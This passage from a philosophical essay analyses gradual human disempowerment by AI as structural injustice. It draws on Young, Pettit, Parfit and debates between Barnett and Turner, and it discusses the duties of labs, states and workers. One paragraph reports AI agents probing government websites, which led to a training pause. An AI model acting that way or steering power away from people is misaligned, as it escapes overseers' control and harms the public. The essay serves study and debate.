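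Wolff suggests that a harm can be unjust even if no one gains from it, either because it falls on people who are already badly off, such as data workers in Nairobi, or because it upsets plans that people had good grounds to make, such as ten years of training for a profession that then disappears. Both could easily happen on the way to disempowerment. But if everyone lost the same influence at the same time, the first reason would not apply and the second would apply equally to all. On Wolff's view, that could be a terrible harm but not clearly an injustice.

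This would affect whom people could blame more than what they should do. Wolff suggests that everyone has some political responsibility to remedy structural harms, even when those harms aren't injustices.

### Can people be dominated by nobody?

Young's definition also covers domination, which on Philip Pettit's account requires an agent who is aware of its power. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Bales, examines what it would mean for AI to gain power and for people to lose it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), Bales describes three ways people could lose power: AI systems could actively exercise power over them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the main part in determining humanity's future. Only the first of these clearly involves a dominator.

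Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it. For example, if automated farms, trucks and commodity traders interfered with one another so badly that nobody could rely on the food supply, people would have lost control of their food, but nothing else would have gained it.

Pettit would probably not call this domination, since, as Hamilton notes, he counts something as interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen a person's choices. A company that could cut off a country's AI services at will would dominate the people who depend on them, and so might an AI system that understood its own power, but a set of interacting programs without intentions would not. Gädeke's systemic domination doesn't require a particular dominator, but it does require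 norms that lower people's standing, which are easy to imagine. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, says that once AI is better at making decisions, letting humans make them would be like leaving big decisions to a ten-year-old.

Young's own 1990 account of domination is easier to apply. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, she described it as institutional conditions that keep people from helping to decide what they do or the conditions in which they do it. A parliament that approved AI-written laws without understanding them would create such conditions even if the laws were excellent and no one was in charge. The drawback is that most people already have little say in the conditions of their lives, so on this account disempowerment by AI would be a more extreme form of something very common.

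### People who do not exist yet

Most of the people who would live under permanent disempowerment have not been born. Complaints on their behalf face what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If governments restrict AI now, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. By 2150 the population may consist entirely of people who would not have existed without the restrictions. A woman born into a disempowered humanity therefore can't say that she would have been better off if governments had restricted AI, because she would not have been born. Joel Feinberg defines harm by that comparison, so on his account nobody has harmed her as long as her life is worth living.

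Theories of structure offer a partial answer, though Young didn't develop hers for this purpose. She compared social positions rather than particular people, and Galtung likewise measured the years of life lost at a position, whoever occupied it. The position of an ordinary citizen in 2150 could be much worse than it needed to be, even if none of those citizens could have occupied a better one. That is a reason to criticise the structure, but it doesn't explain who has a complaint against whom.

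Domination may be grounds for complaint, because it can wrong people without making them worse off. A girl who exists only because her enslaved parents met on a plantation is still wronged by the people who keep her in slavery. However, her enslavers are alive at the same time as she is. If no one rules the citizens of 2150, they could blame only people who died long before.

The non-identity problem also matters less if the change comes soon. Someone born in 2026 will be only 34 in 2060, and she could be much worse off than she would have been if governments had acted when she was a baby.

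### Aristocrats and horses

Matthew Barnett doubts that disempowerment would be bad. Replying to Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, he compared humanity with the aristocrats who lost influence in the Industrial Revolution. Few people regret that change, because individual aristocrats weren't necessarily worse off and almost everyone else gained. He argued that people could similarly trade peacefully with AI systems that have different goals, to the benefit of both. AI systems' interests may also matter morally, in which case counting only the human losses would be arbitrary.

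The history supports him on aristocrats' wealth. A Macmillan textbook says that British landowners declined as a class but suffered little materially as individuals. In the mid-nineteenth century, a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land.

In the same discussion, Ian Turner asked what people would have left to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property, like retired people who live on their savings, and that the law would protect it. Turner replied that chimpanzees could not have made a law to keep humans out of their habitat. He also expected AI systems to invest better than people and eventually own everything.

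Suppose humans begin with 99 percent of all capital and earn 4 percent a year, AI systems begin with 1 percent and earn 8 percent, and both reinvest everything. After about 122 years, AI systems own half of all capital, but people are more than a hundred times richer than when they started. Barnett can therefore be right that people would prosper while Turner is right that their share would shrink towards nothing. People would be safe only as long as the law protected their property, and their influence over the law might well shrink with their share.

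The comparison with aristocrats also fits some people much better than others. According to the textbook, landowners dominated the British Parliament for most of the nineteenth century, so they could protect themselves during their decline. Most workers today own little and have no comparable political power. Turchin, in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, describes the much worse precedent of workhorses, whose number fell from 21 million to 3 million when cars and tractors replaced them. Hardly anyone objected, because horses have no social power. Workers are somewhere between aristocrats and horses because they can vote and organise, but they would have to use these powers while governments still have reasons to respond.

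The two cases also differ morally. Aristocrats lost the power to rule other people, which they had no right to, but kept their rights as citizens. Humanity would lose the power to govern itself. If AI systems have morally important interests, people may have no right to control them completely, but it doesn't follow that the systems may control people. Barnett's argument works best for a future in which humans and AI systems have equal standing and neither can dominate the other, which is hardly the disempowerment that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

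### The calls to slow down

If the outcome is unjust, it would still not be a pure structural injustice in Maeve McKeown's typology, because she requires that such an injustice be unforeseeable and researchers have published warnings. Governments and companies therefore can't later claim that nobody could have known, even though the warnings don't make the outcome certain or even likely. Whether the injustice counts as avoidable depends on whether anyone has the capacity to prevent it.

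Events in September 2026 provide some evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to using outside evaluators, that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk had endorsed the essay. A few days earlier, NDTV reported, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites.

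Others refused. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day, he and six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic's own record is mixed. Semafor reported that in February it had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

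OpenAI's pause is the strongest evidence of capacity, because it shows that a leading company can stop for a while on its own, but it is much weaker evidence that a company could stop for years while its rivals carried on. Like Young's factory owner, the company would need a rule that also bound its competitors. The American government could impose such a rule on all American companies but not on Chinese ones, though Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI. No single agent can prevent the outcome, but a small number of companies and governments probably could if they acted together. In McKeown's terms, the outcome is therefore avoidable for now. It would become deliberate if some of them blocked a remedy to keep their gains.

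However, the pacing proposals mostly address a different danger. Outside evaluators can find out whether an AI system breaks into government websites, but a system that passes every test may replace workers faster because employers will trust it. Slower development would give people more time, but it would not change who owns AI or why states listen to their citizens.

### Duties while people still have influence

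Some of the duties below are proposals from the literature, and others are inferences from Young's four considerations of power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

AI laboratories have the most power over how their models behave, and they profit from people's reliance on them. Sharma and colleagues published the prompts they used to rate conversations so that researchers could compare chatbots from different companies. It seems reasonable to infer that other laboratories should run the same analysis and publish the results. They should also be wary of training models mainly on users' immediate approval. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers to test a scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, and it neither discouraged nor strongly favoured such answers. One can also infer from the laboratories' power and privilege a duty not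 to lobby against rules that would bind all their competitors equally.

For states, Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. But a state that depends on taxes from AI companies would, much like an oil state, have good reason to please the companies and less reason to please its citizens. The tax therefore needs to be combined with another measure, such as giving citizens a legal right to the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 its governor cut the payment roughly in half. Such a payment would be harder to cut if a constitution guaranteed it.

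Workers have the strongest interest in keeping their influence, and they can use it most effectively while employers still need them. *Is Progress Inevitable?* recommends that people outside the elite press now for more transparent institutions. Unions could go further and bargain for part ownership of whatever replaces their members' work. Engineers at AI laboratories are especially well placed to make demands because few people can do their jobs. A data worker who would be dismissed for speaking up has much less power, and on Young's account less is required of her.

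Individual users have the least power. Someone who stops using a chatbot barely affects the economy, and she may lose a useful tool. She has good reasons of her own to make moral and personal decisions herself, but her responsibility for the wider structure is mainly to support organisations that can influence companies and governments.

Even if all these people accept their responsibilities, they may not meet them in time. Young left people free to choose which injustices to work on, and when. This is reasonable for sweatshops, where a shopper who does nothing this year can still help next year, but much less so for a loss that becomes permanent. Suppose workers' bargaining power halves every five years and they need at least 30 percent of its present level to force a reform. They have less than nine years, so a campaign that takes ten years to organise will fail even if everyone eventually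 joins it. Nussbaum's complaint that Young's responsibility always lies in the future is especially strong here, because after some point nobody could carry it out.

People might also not notice what they were losing. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that if AI gradually changes a culture, it also changes the preferences by which people judge the culture, so they may never feel a loss. Boycotts, public consultations and elections would then be inadequate, since all of them depend on people objecting. This is hard to test, because a loss that nobody feels looks much like a change that people welcome. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful. It predicts that people will see who is doing badly under AI's influence and copy those who are doing well, and it argues that a gradual process leaves time to understand problems and respond as they appear, with AI's help. That may be true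 of lost jobs, which governments count every month, but a gradual loss of influence is much harder to measure.

Shared responsibility is therefore probably not enough to prevent an irreversible loss. It can motivate people to demand rules, but those rules have to give particular agents definite duties and deadlines, which Young's account of responsibility does not specify. For example, a government could pass a law now that automatically raises the tax on AI and pays the money to citizens once wages fall below a certain share of national income. Later governments could repeal the law, but they would have to do so openly, and workers would have some power to stop them while wages were still above that level.
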